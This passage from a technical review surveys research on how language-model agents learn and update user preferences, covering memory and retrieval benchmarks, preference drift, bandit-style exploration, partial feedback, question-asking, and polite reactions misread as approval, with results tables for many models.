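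Models resist feedback only partially, even on questions with right answers. *Feedback Friction* found that detailed feedback worked much better than just saying the answer was wrong, raising Llama 4 Maverick's final score on the AIME problems by 27 points to 73%. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well models revise flawed responses, using 1,000 naturalistic examples. A large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without feedback and 89% with it, and a small model improved from 26% to 53%.

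## Long histories, memory stores and changing preferences

An agent can correct a wrong assumption about a user only if it still has the evidence when it makes its next decision. In the calendar test, that evidence was the last 20 clashes. An assistant that works with someone for months collects far more, and some of it goes out of date.

Agents commonly carry evidence from one round to the next by keeping the raw transcript in the prompt, searching a store of past episodes for the few that look relevant, or keeping a short summary of the user's preferences and rewriting it as they learn more. The external memory in the calendar study is a summary of this kind.

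### One preference in three kinds of memory

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user called Mei Ling Chen, who runs a restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she asks the assistant to listen and not lecture, and she likes being comforted with stories and imagery. Over the next two months the restaurant has a fire, the community helps to rebuild it, and she wins a national heritage award. These events change the kind of support she wants, and by the end of November she prefers a step-by-step plan to a story. On 4 December, the night before a radio debate about rezoning her block, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The right reply gives her three steps for the debate, while one of the wrong replies is a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn.

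The transcript contains all of this, but it is about 370,000 tokens long, so a model with a smaller context window has to drop some of it, usually the oldest part. Even a model that can read the whole transcript has to connect a fire in October with the kind of encouragement Chen wants in December.

Retrieval shortens the prompt by selecting episodes that resemble the current request. A request for encouragement resembles the September conversation about the breakup more than a conversation about a fire, so the search will probably return Chen's old preference. Even when the new preference is in the store, the old one matches the request about equally well. *StaleBench* (2026) tested this with facts that had changed, and similarity search returned the outdated version 53% of the time.

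A summary written in September might read "when upset, wants stories and imagery, no lectures". This is short and accurate at the time, but it will be wrong by December unless something prompts the agent to revise it. The conversation about the fire doesn't mention how Chen likes to be comforted, so an agent could add the fire to its notes and leave the line about stories unchanged. The note also lacks the date of the latest evidence and any measure of how sure the agent should be, which a posterior would include.

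### Preferences that change after life events

HorizonBench has 4,245 questions about 360 such users, each with six months of conversation averaging 163,000 tokens. A program first sets the user's preferences at each point, and language models then write conversations to match. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. When one does, two to five related preferences change, and the event comes up in a short conversation that leaves out the new preferences. Later conversations may reveal them. In about two thirds of the histories, the new preference appears more often than the old one.

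Each question has five possible replies that differ only in the preference they fit. To answer correctly, a model must identify the event, infer which preferences it affected and what replaced them, and choose the reply that matches. For comparison, about 41% of the questions concern preferences that never changed.

Li, Paranjape and colleagues kept only the questions, about 9% of the original pool, that five language models had all answered wrongly without seeing the history. This filter removes questions with an obvious answer, but it also means a model relying on general good sense could score well below the 20% expected from guessing. The table shows some of the 25 models they tested.

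| Model | All questions | Changed preferences | Unchanged preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8% | 51.3% | 54.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8% | 46.7% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 38.4% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.0% | 32.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.8% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 23.9% | 25.7% |
| o3 | 16.5% | 14.9% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 12.2% | 15.4% |
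| Average of all 25 | 26.3% | 25.1% | 27.9% |

The answer key seems mostly sound. Three annotators read the old preference and the user's messages about the life event, and the majority chose the reference value in 87% of 60 cases. Their task was easier than the models' because they didn't have to find the evidence.

### How many errors come from outdated preferences

Every model did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 percentage points, so most of the difficulty was present even when preferences had not changed.

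The wrong answers are a more direct measure of how often models follow an outdated preference. When a preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies usually fits the old one, so a model that chose evenly among the wrong replies would pick it in 25% of its mistakes. The actual average was 29.2%. If a share x of the mistakes came from following the old preference and the rest were spread evenly, then x + (1 − x)/4 = 0.292, so x is about 6%.

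Even this small effect depends on which model wrote the conversation histories. The rate was 38.2% for histories written by o3, 25.7% for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those by Gemini 3 Flash. Models clearly favoured the old preference only with the o3 histories. Li, Paranjape and colleagues claim that all 25 models favour outdated preferences. This is true of the pooled results, but it rests mainly on fewer than a quarter of the questions.

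The evidence from newer models is stronger. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answered 200 questions about changed preferences, each with the history cut down to the relevant conversations, typically about 5,300 tokens. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history (28.5% and 63.5%). GPT-6 Astra chose the old preference on 76 questions, about half of its mistakes, and Gemini 4 Argon did so on 47, more than half of its mistakes. The length of the history was therefore not the main problem for these models. Even when given only the relevant conversations, they often failed to infer that the preference had changed.

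The researchers then added one sentence in which the user stated the change. GPT-6 Astra's score rose 22 points to 49%, and Gemini 4 Argon's rose 11 points to 69%. So inferring the change was a large part of the difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra still got about half of the questions wrong when the user had just stated the answer. VitaBench 2.0 similarly found that giving agents the user's true preferences removed few of their failures.

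### What retrieval and notes leave out

On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 52.1% of the questions about changed preferences correctly when it had the full history. It scored 42.2% with only the ten turns that a keyword search ranked highest, about 40% with searches that compare meanings rather than words, and 42.8% with only the ten latest turns. The four other models tested also did worse with every kind of retrieval than with the full history.

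The program that generated the histories recorded which conversation contained each life event, so the researchers could check what the search had missed. Keyword search found that conversation for 18.5% of the questions, less often than a random selection of the same size would have (22.1%). As in Chen's case, the search missed conversations because one about a fire or a new job shares few words with a question about the preference it changed.

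Answering from notes barely changed the score in one test and lowered it in another. With Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts as conversations arrive, GPT-4.1 scored 19.9%, about the same as its 19.3% with the full history. In the 200-question test, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon wrote up to 400 words of notes from the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any preference that had changed, and then answered from the notes alone. GPT-6 Astra fell from 27% to 21.5% and Gemini 4 Argon from 58% to 42%. The notes were short, but one sentence would have been enough to record the tested preference. The models had to choose what to write before they saw the question, and they could not record a change they had not detected.

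An agent may do better if it resolves conflicts between memories when it writes to its memory instead of when it reads from it. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier one. It found that a system that decided at write time which memories were still valid did substantially better, and that a model could recognize a memory as outdated and still act on it.

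### Sixty sessions with the same user

Memory should be easier to use when preferences don't change. In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) built simulated users who solved maths, logic and medical problems with an assistant over many sessions. Each user had fixed preferences about how the assistant should work, such as putting the key points at the end, and objected when the assistant ignored them. The assistant wrote notes after each session and received them in its prompt for the next. Over 20 sessions, its results improved fastest at the beginning and then levelled off, as they should if it was learning. However, each user had only three preferences.

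Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) used a much harder test in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*. They tested each of six kinds of memory in 3,600 sessions, 60 for each of 60 users. The sessions involved maths and programming problems, and users had an average of 43 preferences each. The assistant was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A session timed out if it reached ten turns without finishing, and the researchers measured user effort by the number of tokens the user wrote.

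| Memory | Tasks solved | Sessions timed out | User tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 29.2% | 233 |
| Full history | 52.4% | 31.4% | 214 |
| All extracted preferences | 50.9% | 33.4% | 227 |
| Notes after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 208 |
| Retrieved preferences | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188 |
| Retrieved preferences, adjusted to the user | 55.2% | 26.4% | 194 |

No memory method clearly raised the share of tasks solved. The best one beat having no memory by 0.9 points, which is within sampling error. The methods did reduce how much the user had to write, by about 11% with notes and about 17% with the adjusted retrieval method. Plain retrieval saved the most writing but had many more timeouts. Hao and colleagues attribute the timeouts to an overload of preferences, which led the assistant to hedge or ask too many questions.

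The adjusted method keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each user and updates it according to whether the user's next message sounds satisfied. The vector then raises or lowers the rank of each stored preference. Compared with notes, this method reduced timeouts by 2.4 points and user tokens by 14. Both differences were significant at the 5% level, though timeouts only just (p = 0.046), and the tests were one-sided and were not corrected for the number of comparisons. The similarity of two users' vectors was barely related to the overlap in their preferences, with a rank correlation of 0.04.

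It is also doubtful that any of these assistants got better at the tasks over the 60 sessions. In the second half, the assistant with notes solved 51.8% of tasks and the one with adjusted retrieval solved 54.1%, down from about 57% and 56% in the first half, as estimated from the overall averages. The later problems may have been harder, and Hao and colleagues give no second-half figure for the assistant without memory, so memory could have prevented a larger decline. But these figures don't support their conclusion that the assistant's learning across sessions improved over time.

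The form of the memory mattered as well as its content. The assistant followed notes in ordinary language more readily than condition-and-action rules, which it often treated as background data and did not follow. A larger model might not need preferences to be stored in ordinary language.

### Does a cleaner history help?

If long histories confuse models, removing the irrelevant parts should improve their decisions. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three simple games where a program can always calculate the exact state of play. In one, the agent must delete items from a list until it matches a target. Every deletion shifts the positions of the remaining items, so the agent must track the current list. The researchers could give the agent the current state, a hint about the best next step, or both. Whenever they gave it the state, they could also delete the rest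 of the history, because the state alone was enough to choose the best move.

The experiments mainly used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and reasoning mode turned off. Larger models were given longer tasks so that all sizes started with similar success rates. Deleting the history helped the 4B and 8B models but hurt the 14B and 32B ones. GPT-4o also showed signs of a decline. Larger models gained more from being told the state. Deletion helped most in the list game and hurt performance in a grid navigation game.

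So there is no single figure for how much of the failure comes from handling the history. Rakhsha and colleagues replaced the history with an exact state, and larger models did worse even though the shortened prompt contained all the information they needed. They may have been using their own earlier reasoning, which was deleted with the rest of the history. Deletion is even riskier for a preference-learning agent, because no program can calculate a real user's exact preferences to replace the history.

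*Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (Yang, Leitner and Burke, 2025) is often taken as evidence that feedback itself distracts models. It also used small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which had to steer a figure across a grid to a goal. The researchers started with a basic prompt and added information step by step. The table shows how often the models reached the goal in 100 attempts on two grids without obstacles.

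| Prompt | Llama, 5×5 grid | Llama, 16×16 grid | Qwen, 5×5 grid | Qwen, 16×16 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and current position | 98% | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| + instruction to reason step by step | 98% | 94% | 92% | 97% |
| + results of earlier moves | 96% | 64% | 0% | 82% |
| + reward for each move | 93% | 63% | 63% | 89% |
| + total reward so far | 95% | 79% | 61% | 99% |
| + model's own summary of its strategy | 33% | 0% | 88% | 69% |

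The additions often made performance worse, but it did not decline steadily as the prompt grew. Qwen's success rate on the small grid fell to zero when the prompt listed its earlier moves, then recovered with further additions and ended higher than it started. Distraction by a longer prompt cannot easily explain this recovery. The most damaging addition was Llama's summary of its own strategy, which lowered its success rate on the small grid below the 44% achieved by an agent moving at random. When the researchers added only this summary to the basic prompt, Llama never reached the goal on either grid.

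For an agent that keeps notes on a user, this result suggests a risk in the notes more than in the feedback. A model that writes down a bad rule and then reads it before every decision can do worse than one that remembers nothing. Both models are small and old, and navigating a grid doesn't involve anyone's preferences, so it's unclear how far this applies to current models.

### Real purchase histories

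Simulated users have preferences that someone wrote down in advance, which may be easier or harder to learn than real people's. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real shoppers on a video platform with a built-in store. Each of its 5,648 cases comes from one person who searched, compared products and bought something within half an hour. The model gets up to 60 records from the previous two months and must identify which product the person bought, out of about 14 they had looked at.

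On the shopper's vague first search, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), GPT-5.2 picked the right product 23.8% of the time without the history and 25.6% with it. DeepSeek-R1 went from 22.2% to 24.2%. UniSAR, a conventional recommender system trained on purchase data, went from 14.1% to 25.9%. UniSAR gained so much partly because it interprets the search poorly, but its gain still shows that the histories contain useful information.

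The language models used some of that information. In a simpler test, GPT-5.2 had to say which of two products the shopper had bought. It was right 71% of the time with no history, 68% with another person's history and 83% with the shopper's own. It could evidently match a person to a product, but the gain from the history was much harder to see when it had to choose among 14 similar products.

Longer or better organized histories did little to help. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did slightly worse with 240 records than with 60. Replacing the raw records with a list of extracted preferences raised Qwen3's score from 22.9% to 24.8% and left GPT-5.2's unchanged. These results agree with those for simulated users.

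The comparison with people is less discouraging than the one in HorizonBench. On a sample of 100 cases, human judges picked the purchased product 34% of the time from the vague search, against 25% for GPT-5.2. With the shopper's last and most specific search, the figures were 40% and 38%. These judges were not the shoppers, so 40% is not the highest possible accuracy, but it suggests that a large part of real purchasing can't be predicted from such records. Stock, promotions and the order in which a site displays its products also affect what people buy. A model that fails on a simulated user has usually missed available information, but this is much less certain with a real user.

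### Preferences that change during a task

Some preferences change within minutes, before long-term memory plays any role. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks in which simulated users have four kinds of preference. Users reveal some preferences only when the agent asks, and they are flexible about others. A third kind is impossible to satisfy, such as a colour that is out of stock, and the user accepts an alternative once the agent explains the problem. Users form the fourth kind only when the agent mentions something they had not considered, such as a meal included with a flight.

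The table gives average satisfaction, from 0 to 1, for two of the five models in the tasks they completed.

| Preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, shopping | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated until the agent asks | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Impossible, with an alternative | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
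| Formed during the task | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

Flexible preferences scored highest partly because an agent gets some credit even when it doesn't satisfy them. Preferences that form during the task were by far the hardest in shopping, although the 100 tasks contained only about 35 of them. In travel, impossible preferences were at least as hard for most models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model, satisfied every preference in about a quarter of the shopping tasks and a fifth of the travel tasks.

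A whole task fits easily into one prompt, so forgetting can't explain these results. The agents often didn't bring up the information that would have led the user to form or revise a preference. In the shopping tasks, most of them sent the user only a few messages, and DeepSeek-V3.2 typically sent none. Telling the agents to consider at every step whether they were unsure about the user's preferences made no consistent difference to the stronger models, and it led the weaker ones to ask so many questions that they often failed to finish.

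### How much to forget

An agent that weights all its evidence equally learns a stable preference as accurately as possible but responds very slowly to a change. An agent that relies on recent evidence responds faster but estimates a stable preference less accurately. Suppose again that each decision gives a reading of a preference weight with noise of variance 1, and that the agent averages the last W readings. If the preference is stable, the typical error of the average is 1/√W. The last column of the table shows the agent's average estimate if the true weight switched from −1 to +1 ten decisions ago.

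| Readings used (W) | Typical error, stable preference | Average estimate ten decisions after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | +1.0 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.8 |

With five readings, the agent has fully caught up after the switch, but its estimates are always rough. With 100, its estimates are precise while nothing changes, but it is still confidently wrong after the switch. Preferences never changed in the calendar test, so dropping older decisions could only lose information.

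Keeping every old memory can severely hurt performance when preferences reverse. In *TEPA* (2026), agents had a long-term profile of the user and fresh feedback from the current session. After a complete reversal, agents that only added to the profile succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 84% for agents with no memory. A system that tested new memories and revoked old ones did far better, but overall it only matched the agents with no memory.

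Hao and colleagues tried to get both benefits by giving each user two vectors. One builds up over all sessions and never fades. The other starts at zero in each session, and every update first shrinks it by a fixed proportion, so old signals gradually lose weight. In a test with GPT-4o mini, the assistant solved 74% of tasks with both vectors and 70% with neither. With only 150 sessions per condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

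Bayes' rule offers a more principled solution, which is to include the possibility of change in the model of the user. If h is the probability that the user's preferences change between two rounds, the learner mixes a little of its original prior into its belief before each new choice:

next prior = (1 − h) × current posterior + h × original prior

In the four-type example, suppose a user makes 20 choices that fit only type A and then turns into type B. A learner that assumes fixed preferences needs 21 choices that fit only B before it rates B the most likely type. With h = 0.02, the learner gives B a probability of 0.59 after just two. However, it would also wrongly favour B if a user who had not changed made two stray choices in a row for B's favourite. Such runs are rare in this example, but the problem gets worse when each choice reveals less about the user.

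A sensible value of h depends on how often people's preferences change. To set the rate of change in HorizonBench, Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described new experiences they had planned. For each one, they rated six preferences it might affect, before the event and two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a threshold of two points, the figure was 46%. Some of this movement is probably noise, since people don't give the same rating every time. The researchers also did not subtract the changes that would have occurred without an event. The participants were unusual in that 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40.

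These figures suggest that h should be low in ordinary weeks and higher after an event such as Chen's fire, but only for the preferences that the event could plausibly affect. The agent can benefit from this without guessing the new preference correctly. If the fire makes the agent less sure that Chen still wants stories, it has a reason to ask her.

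## Feedback that is partial, polite or wrong

In the calendar and flight tests, models received the user's choice after every round, so poor exploration cannot explain why they failed to improve. Outside such tests, an agent usually gets less information. If it books a restaurant and the user replies "thanks", it learns nothing about the restaurants it passed over, and the user may just be being polite. So the agent also has to choose what to find out and judge what a reaction means.

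### Regret and learning from comparisons

Regret measures how much a learner loses by not choosing the best option. Write μ* for the expected reward of the best option and μ(t) for that of the option chosen in round t. The regret after T rounds is

R(T) = [μ* − μ(1)] + [μ* − μ(2)] + … + [μ* − μ(T)]

Suppose a user enjoys an Italian restaurant on 60% of visits and a Thai one on 50%. Every Thai booking adds 0.1 to the regret, even if the user enjoys that evening. If an agent always books the Thai restaurant, its regret is 5 after 50 rounds and keeps growing at the same rate. If it books the Thai restaurant ten times and then settles on the Italian one, its regret stays at 1.

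Many people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to rate one of them. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options each round and finds out only which one the user prefers. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) describes these answers with the standard Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit formula with two options.

Strong and weak regret both measure how far the compared options fall short of the best one. If the best option would beat option i 70% of the time, option i has a gap of 0.2, the excess over an even chance. Strong regret adds the gaps of both options in each pair, while weak regret counts only the better option's gap. A learner that always compares the best option with option i therefore has no weak regret but accumulates 0.2 of strong regret per round. To stop accumulating strong regret, it must pair the best option with itself,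 which amounts to ending the comparisons.

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Numeric Rewards*, gave language models this task along with a summary of past comparisons. When the preferences were consistently ordered, GPT-4 Turbo had lower weak regret than specialized algorithms because it quickly included the best option in its pairs. However, its strong regret was higher than that of the best algorithms because it kept comparing the same few top options, even when prompted to settle. Part of this failure is specific to the task, since GPT-4 Turbo wrongly ruled out comparing an option with itself. When the researchers supplied a misleading history of early comparisons, the model could also get stuck choosing among inferior options, which is a more general weakness.

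### Settling on an option too early

Agents that get success or failure as feedback often have the opposite problem and settle on one option too soon. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent passed simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers for 50 rounds. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%. Before each choice, the agent saw how often it had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right. The prompt also included a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

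The researchers ran this 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. All three models tended to choose the same peer in nearly all 50 rounds, and in many runs that peer was B.

A learner that always picks the option with the best record so far can easily get stuck this way. Suppose it tries each peer once, and A fails while B succeeds, which happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of runs. A's success rate is now zero and B's will always stay above zero, so the learner never asks A again. Choi and colleagues prove that such a learner's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

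Fifty rounds are too few to separate 60% from 50% reliably, so an agent can end up with B without having judged badly. Even an agent that tried each peer 25 times would see B ahead in about a fifth of runs. The stronger evidence of bad judgement is that the models committed to a peer after only a few rounds. Qwen2.5-7B often did so even when one peer was right 50% of the time and the other 10%, and it frequently gave nearly all the questions to the worse one. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but still often committed early.

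A standard remedy is the Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's record. If the agent has tried option i n(i) times in t rounds, the option's score is

score(i) = success rate of i + √(ln t / n(i))

Suppose that after ten rounds B has succeeded in five of nine attempts, while A has failed its only attempt. B's score is 0.56 + 0.51 = 1.06 and A's is 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the rule selects A next.

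Choi and colleagues tested how much of this rule Qwen2.5-7B needed help with, using one peer that was right 60% of the time and another that was right 40% of the time. The table shows how often the agent chose the weaker peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| Who applies the UCB rule | Runs that ended on the weaker peer | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the model sees only the record | 50.0% | 20.0 |
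| Model, with the formula in its prompt | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| Calculator computes the scores, model chooses | 0.0% | 9.9 |
| Program does everything | 0.0% | 9.8 |

(Each wrong choice here costs 0.2, so 50 rounds can add up to at most 10. The regret column must come from longer runs or use another unit, but the rows remain comparable.)

The model chose well once it had the scores, so it needed help calculating them, not using them. Filbry and colleagues found something similar for belief updates that required a simulation. A developer could supply such scores to an assistant that chooses among a few fixed options, but this is harder when every clash or menu is new.

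GPT-5 also settled on one choice early in a larger test, where four models chose which model to consult on hard science questions. It picked Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, in 294 of 297 interactions. Other tasks produced similar results. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple explore-then-exploit programs beat language models on every task tested. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B often found a good point on a landscape early and spent most of its remaining attempts nearby, missing the highest peak.

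Descriptions of the options can make early commitment worse. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that models explored less when the options had meaningful labels. This improved performance when the labels matched the rewards but severely damaged it when they were misleading. Almost every option an assistant considers has a meaningful label, so an assistant that expects incident meetings to matter most may never find out that its user would rather skip them.

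### Feedback that names only some of the problems

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a scheduling task with many hidden preferences. Each worker ranks all the tasks, and each task has a ranking of all the workers, based for example on suitability. The agent proposes a complete assignment in each of up to 100 rounds. After each proposal, the feedback names a few "blocking pairs", meaning a worker and a task that are each ranked above the other's current match. At the hardest level, there are 50 workers and the feedback names at most five such pairs, chosen at random.

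Suppose Ana has task 1, Ben has task 2, and the feedback names Ana and task 2. The agent learns that Ana prefers task 2 to task 1 and that she ranks above Ben for task 2. It doesn't learn where Ana ranks task 3, or whether any other pair is also blocking. But this feedback is enough in principle, because known algorithms can find an assignment with no blocking pairs when given one blocking pair per round.

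The score compares the number of blocking pairs in the agent's final assignment with the average for random assignments, so a score of 0 is no better than random and 100 is perfect. The agents could look up earlier attempts and write notes. The last column gives the average length of the longest preference rankings in the notes. For example, "Ana prefers task 2 to task 1" has a length of two.

| Model | Score, hardest level | Notes that discuss preferences | Length of rankings in notes |
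|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.5 | 73.5% | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 65.7% | 3.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7 | 33.8% | 2.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.3 | 53.9% | 2.22 |
| o4-mini | 19.8 | 55.5% | 2.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.1 | 30.5% | 2.48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.9 | 73.5% | 1.91 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 59.4% | 1.72 |

GPT-4.1 wrote about preferences as often as GPT-5 did but combined fewer of them into longer rankings. The weaker models also more often proposed assignments with a blocking pair that the feedback had already named. How often a model repeated pairs this way explained 86% of the variation in scores at the hardest level, though this result is based on only eight models. Counting repeated pairs also slightly overstates how much feedback the models ignored. Suppose the feedback names Ana and task 2 as a blocking pair when she has task 1. If they block again when she has task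 3, the agent has not necessarily overlooked anything, because the feedback showed only that she prefers task 2 to task 1.

GPT-5 barely improved over the year on the calendar task, but its score on the scheduling task indicates that it can learn a large set of preferences from partial feedback. That task made learning easier because the preferences were exact, each report was a clear comparison, and the agent could consult its whole record. The agent also did not have to work out from a meeting's description why someone would choose it.

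### Asking useful questions

An assistant can often get better feedback by asking for it. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with simulated travellers who start with a vague request and reveal their preferences indirectly. A traveller who wants direct flights might mention a tightly packed schedule. The agent has up to 20 turns to question the traveller, search for options and recommend one in each category, such as flights or hotels.

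Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences by asking, but found only 26% of them this way. It learned another 8% because the simulator reveals a preference when a conversation stops making progress. Across the three best-scoring models, only 24 to 29% of messages to the traveller successfully probed an actual preference. Allowing more turns did not reliably help, because longer conversations often became repetitive or drifted off topic.

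GPT-4o scored 0.33 out of 1 when limited to one recommendation per category and 0.71 when allowed several. But it uncovered fewer preferences by asking when it was allowed several (13% instead of 24%), so it probably scored higher by covering more possibilities. The benchmark may be harsher than a real conversation because it counts vague questions as failures, while a real traveller might answer "What matters to you in a hotel?" with several preferences at once.

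The value of a question depends on what the agent already believes. Expected information gain is the average amount by which the answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy. If the user always answers truthfully, the gain from a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p is

gain = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

After the first round of the four-type example, A and B each had a probability of 0.47, and C and D each had 0.03. A question that separates A and C from B and D has an even chance of a "yes", so its answer provides one bit of information. Asking whether the user is type C provides only about 0.2 bits on average, because the answer is almost certainly "no".

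Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, built a Bayesian program that always asks the question with the highest expected gain, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate it. They used three tasks. In the one closest to an assistant's work, a simulated user gives hidden weights to eight attributes of films. The agent asks the user to compare ten pairs of films the user has seen, then recommends one of 40 the user hasn't seen. In another task, the agent works out the contents of three hidden logic circuits, and in the third it guesses a secret word from feedback on each letter.

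The table compares the untrained model with one trained to write down its belief before each question.

| Task and measure | Untrained model | Trained model | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits: asked the most informative question | 24% | 97% | 96% |
| Circuits: solved all three | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| Films: recommended the user's favourite | 3% | 35% | 41% |
| Secret word: average attempts | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

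On the circuits, the untrained model did no better than random questioning, which picks the most informative question 28% of the time. With films, it never asked the most informative question, but only because every question it wrote had the wrong format. After training, it asked that question just 7% of the time. The trained model could still do well because many of the 190 possible pairs are nearly as informative as the best one.

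The models had trouble using answers as well as asking questions. In 80% of the word games, the untrained model's first three guesses revealed enough to identify the secret, yet it repeated itself and took 32 attempts on average. A film model that learned to imitate only the questions, without writing down a belief, recommended the favourite 8.5% of the time. Giving it the program's questions and answers made no difference. But when a program made the recommendation from the model's own questions and answers, it picked the favourite 30.5% of the time. The model had obtained useful answers but failed to turn them into a decision, as models also did in the flight task.

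Li, Chang and Garcia trained each version only once, and their simulated users never gave a wrong answer. The skill was also narrow, since models trained on two of the tasks did about as badly on the third as the untrained model.

### Polite reactions mistaken for approval

Real users don't always give accurate feedback. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied a model that keeps learning from its own work and has to decide which attempts were good. The study covered 127 simulated runs of two weeks to a year, mostly with Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough for a phone. These models' weights changed during the runs, unlike those of the models in the calendar test.

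Every day, the model attempted 30 new tasks. A judge selected the successful attempts, and at night a program trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) on them. Regular tests on separate tasks measured the model's progress. Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request.

Kongsilp compared five ways of judging success. The table gives average exam scores out of 100 after two weeks with a user who reacted plainly to the purchase. The separate reader's score comes from a second experiment, in which the true outcome gave a nearly identical score of 62.0.

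| Judge | Information used | Score, day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Benchmark's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | User's type of reaction, read without error | 41.6 |
| Separate reader | User's request, words and next move | 39.7 |
| Model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| Model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| No training | None | 14.2 |

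The models that judged themselves improved quickly and then declined. Without the user's words, they averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two weeks. Five runs with the user's words continued for a year and ended at an average of 5, while a model trained on true outcomes was at 61. Three other adapter designs, meant to protect earlier learning, did not stop the decline.

These scores mostly reflect whether the model completed a purchase at all. Before training, it bought something in 19% of the exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training with true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. A score near zero therefore means that the model had stopped completing purchases, not that it had misjudged what people wanted.

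Kongsilp then made the simulated users more realistic by having some of them complain politely, give vague replies or thank the assistant after a failure. One shopper wanted size 6.5 loafers for under $60, but the assistant bought nothing. The shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second version of the separate reader gave this reaction the top score, so the failed attempt became training material.

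In three of the five runs with this reader, the examples the model learned from on the first night included one to three such failures. Scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57. A single mistake can do this much damage because the models had at most six examples to learn from that night. A model that no longer completes purchases then produces more failures that users respond to politely.

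The third version of the reader first checked whether each reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored those that weren't. In recorded conversations, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. This was not an independent test, because Kongsilp had built this version after seeing the failure, and its labelling guide included a reaction almost identical to the shopper's. Four of the five new runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from one polite give-up.

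The four good runs then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their examples were failures. The strict reader accepted only about two examples a day, a tenth as many as the true outcome supplied. The shortage of examples may have caused the decline, but some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two examples a day would help settle the question, but Kongsilp did not run that test.

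### Users who cannot see the result

Reading a reaction accurately helps little if the user doesn't know whether the task succeeded. Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests by changing bookings or orders in a database that the customer can't see. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. In one case, the customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights, and the agent failed to complete the task. The customer thanked it warmly anyway, and the reader took this as approval. Over the 30-day runs, 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted as successes were failures.

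Bayes' rule shows why. Before any training, the reader detected approval after 6% of successful airline conversations and 30% of failed ones. Approval was thus five times as likely after a failure, perhaps partly because some airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request. If an agent succeeds in a quarter of airline tasks, the share of approvals that follow a success is

(0.25 × 0.06) / (0.25 × 0.06 + 0.75 × 0.30) = 0.06

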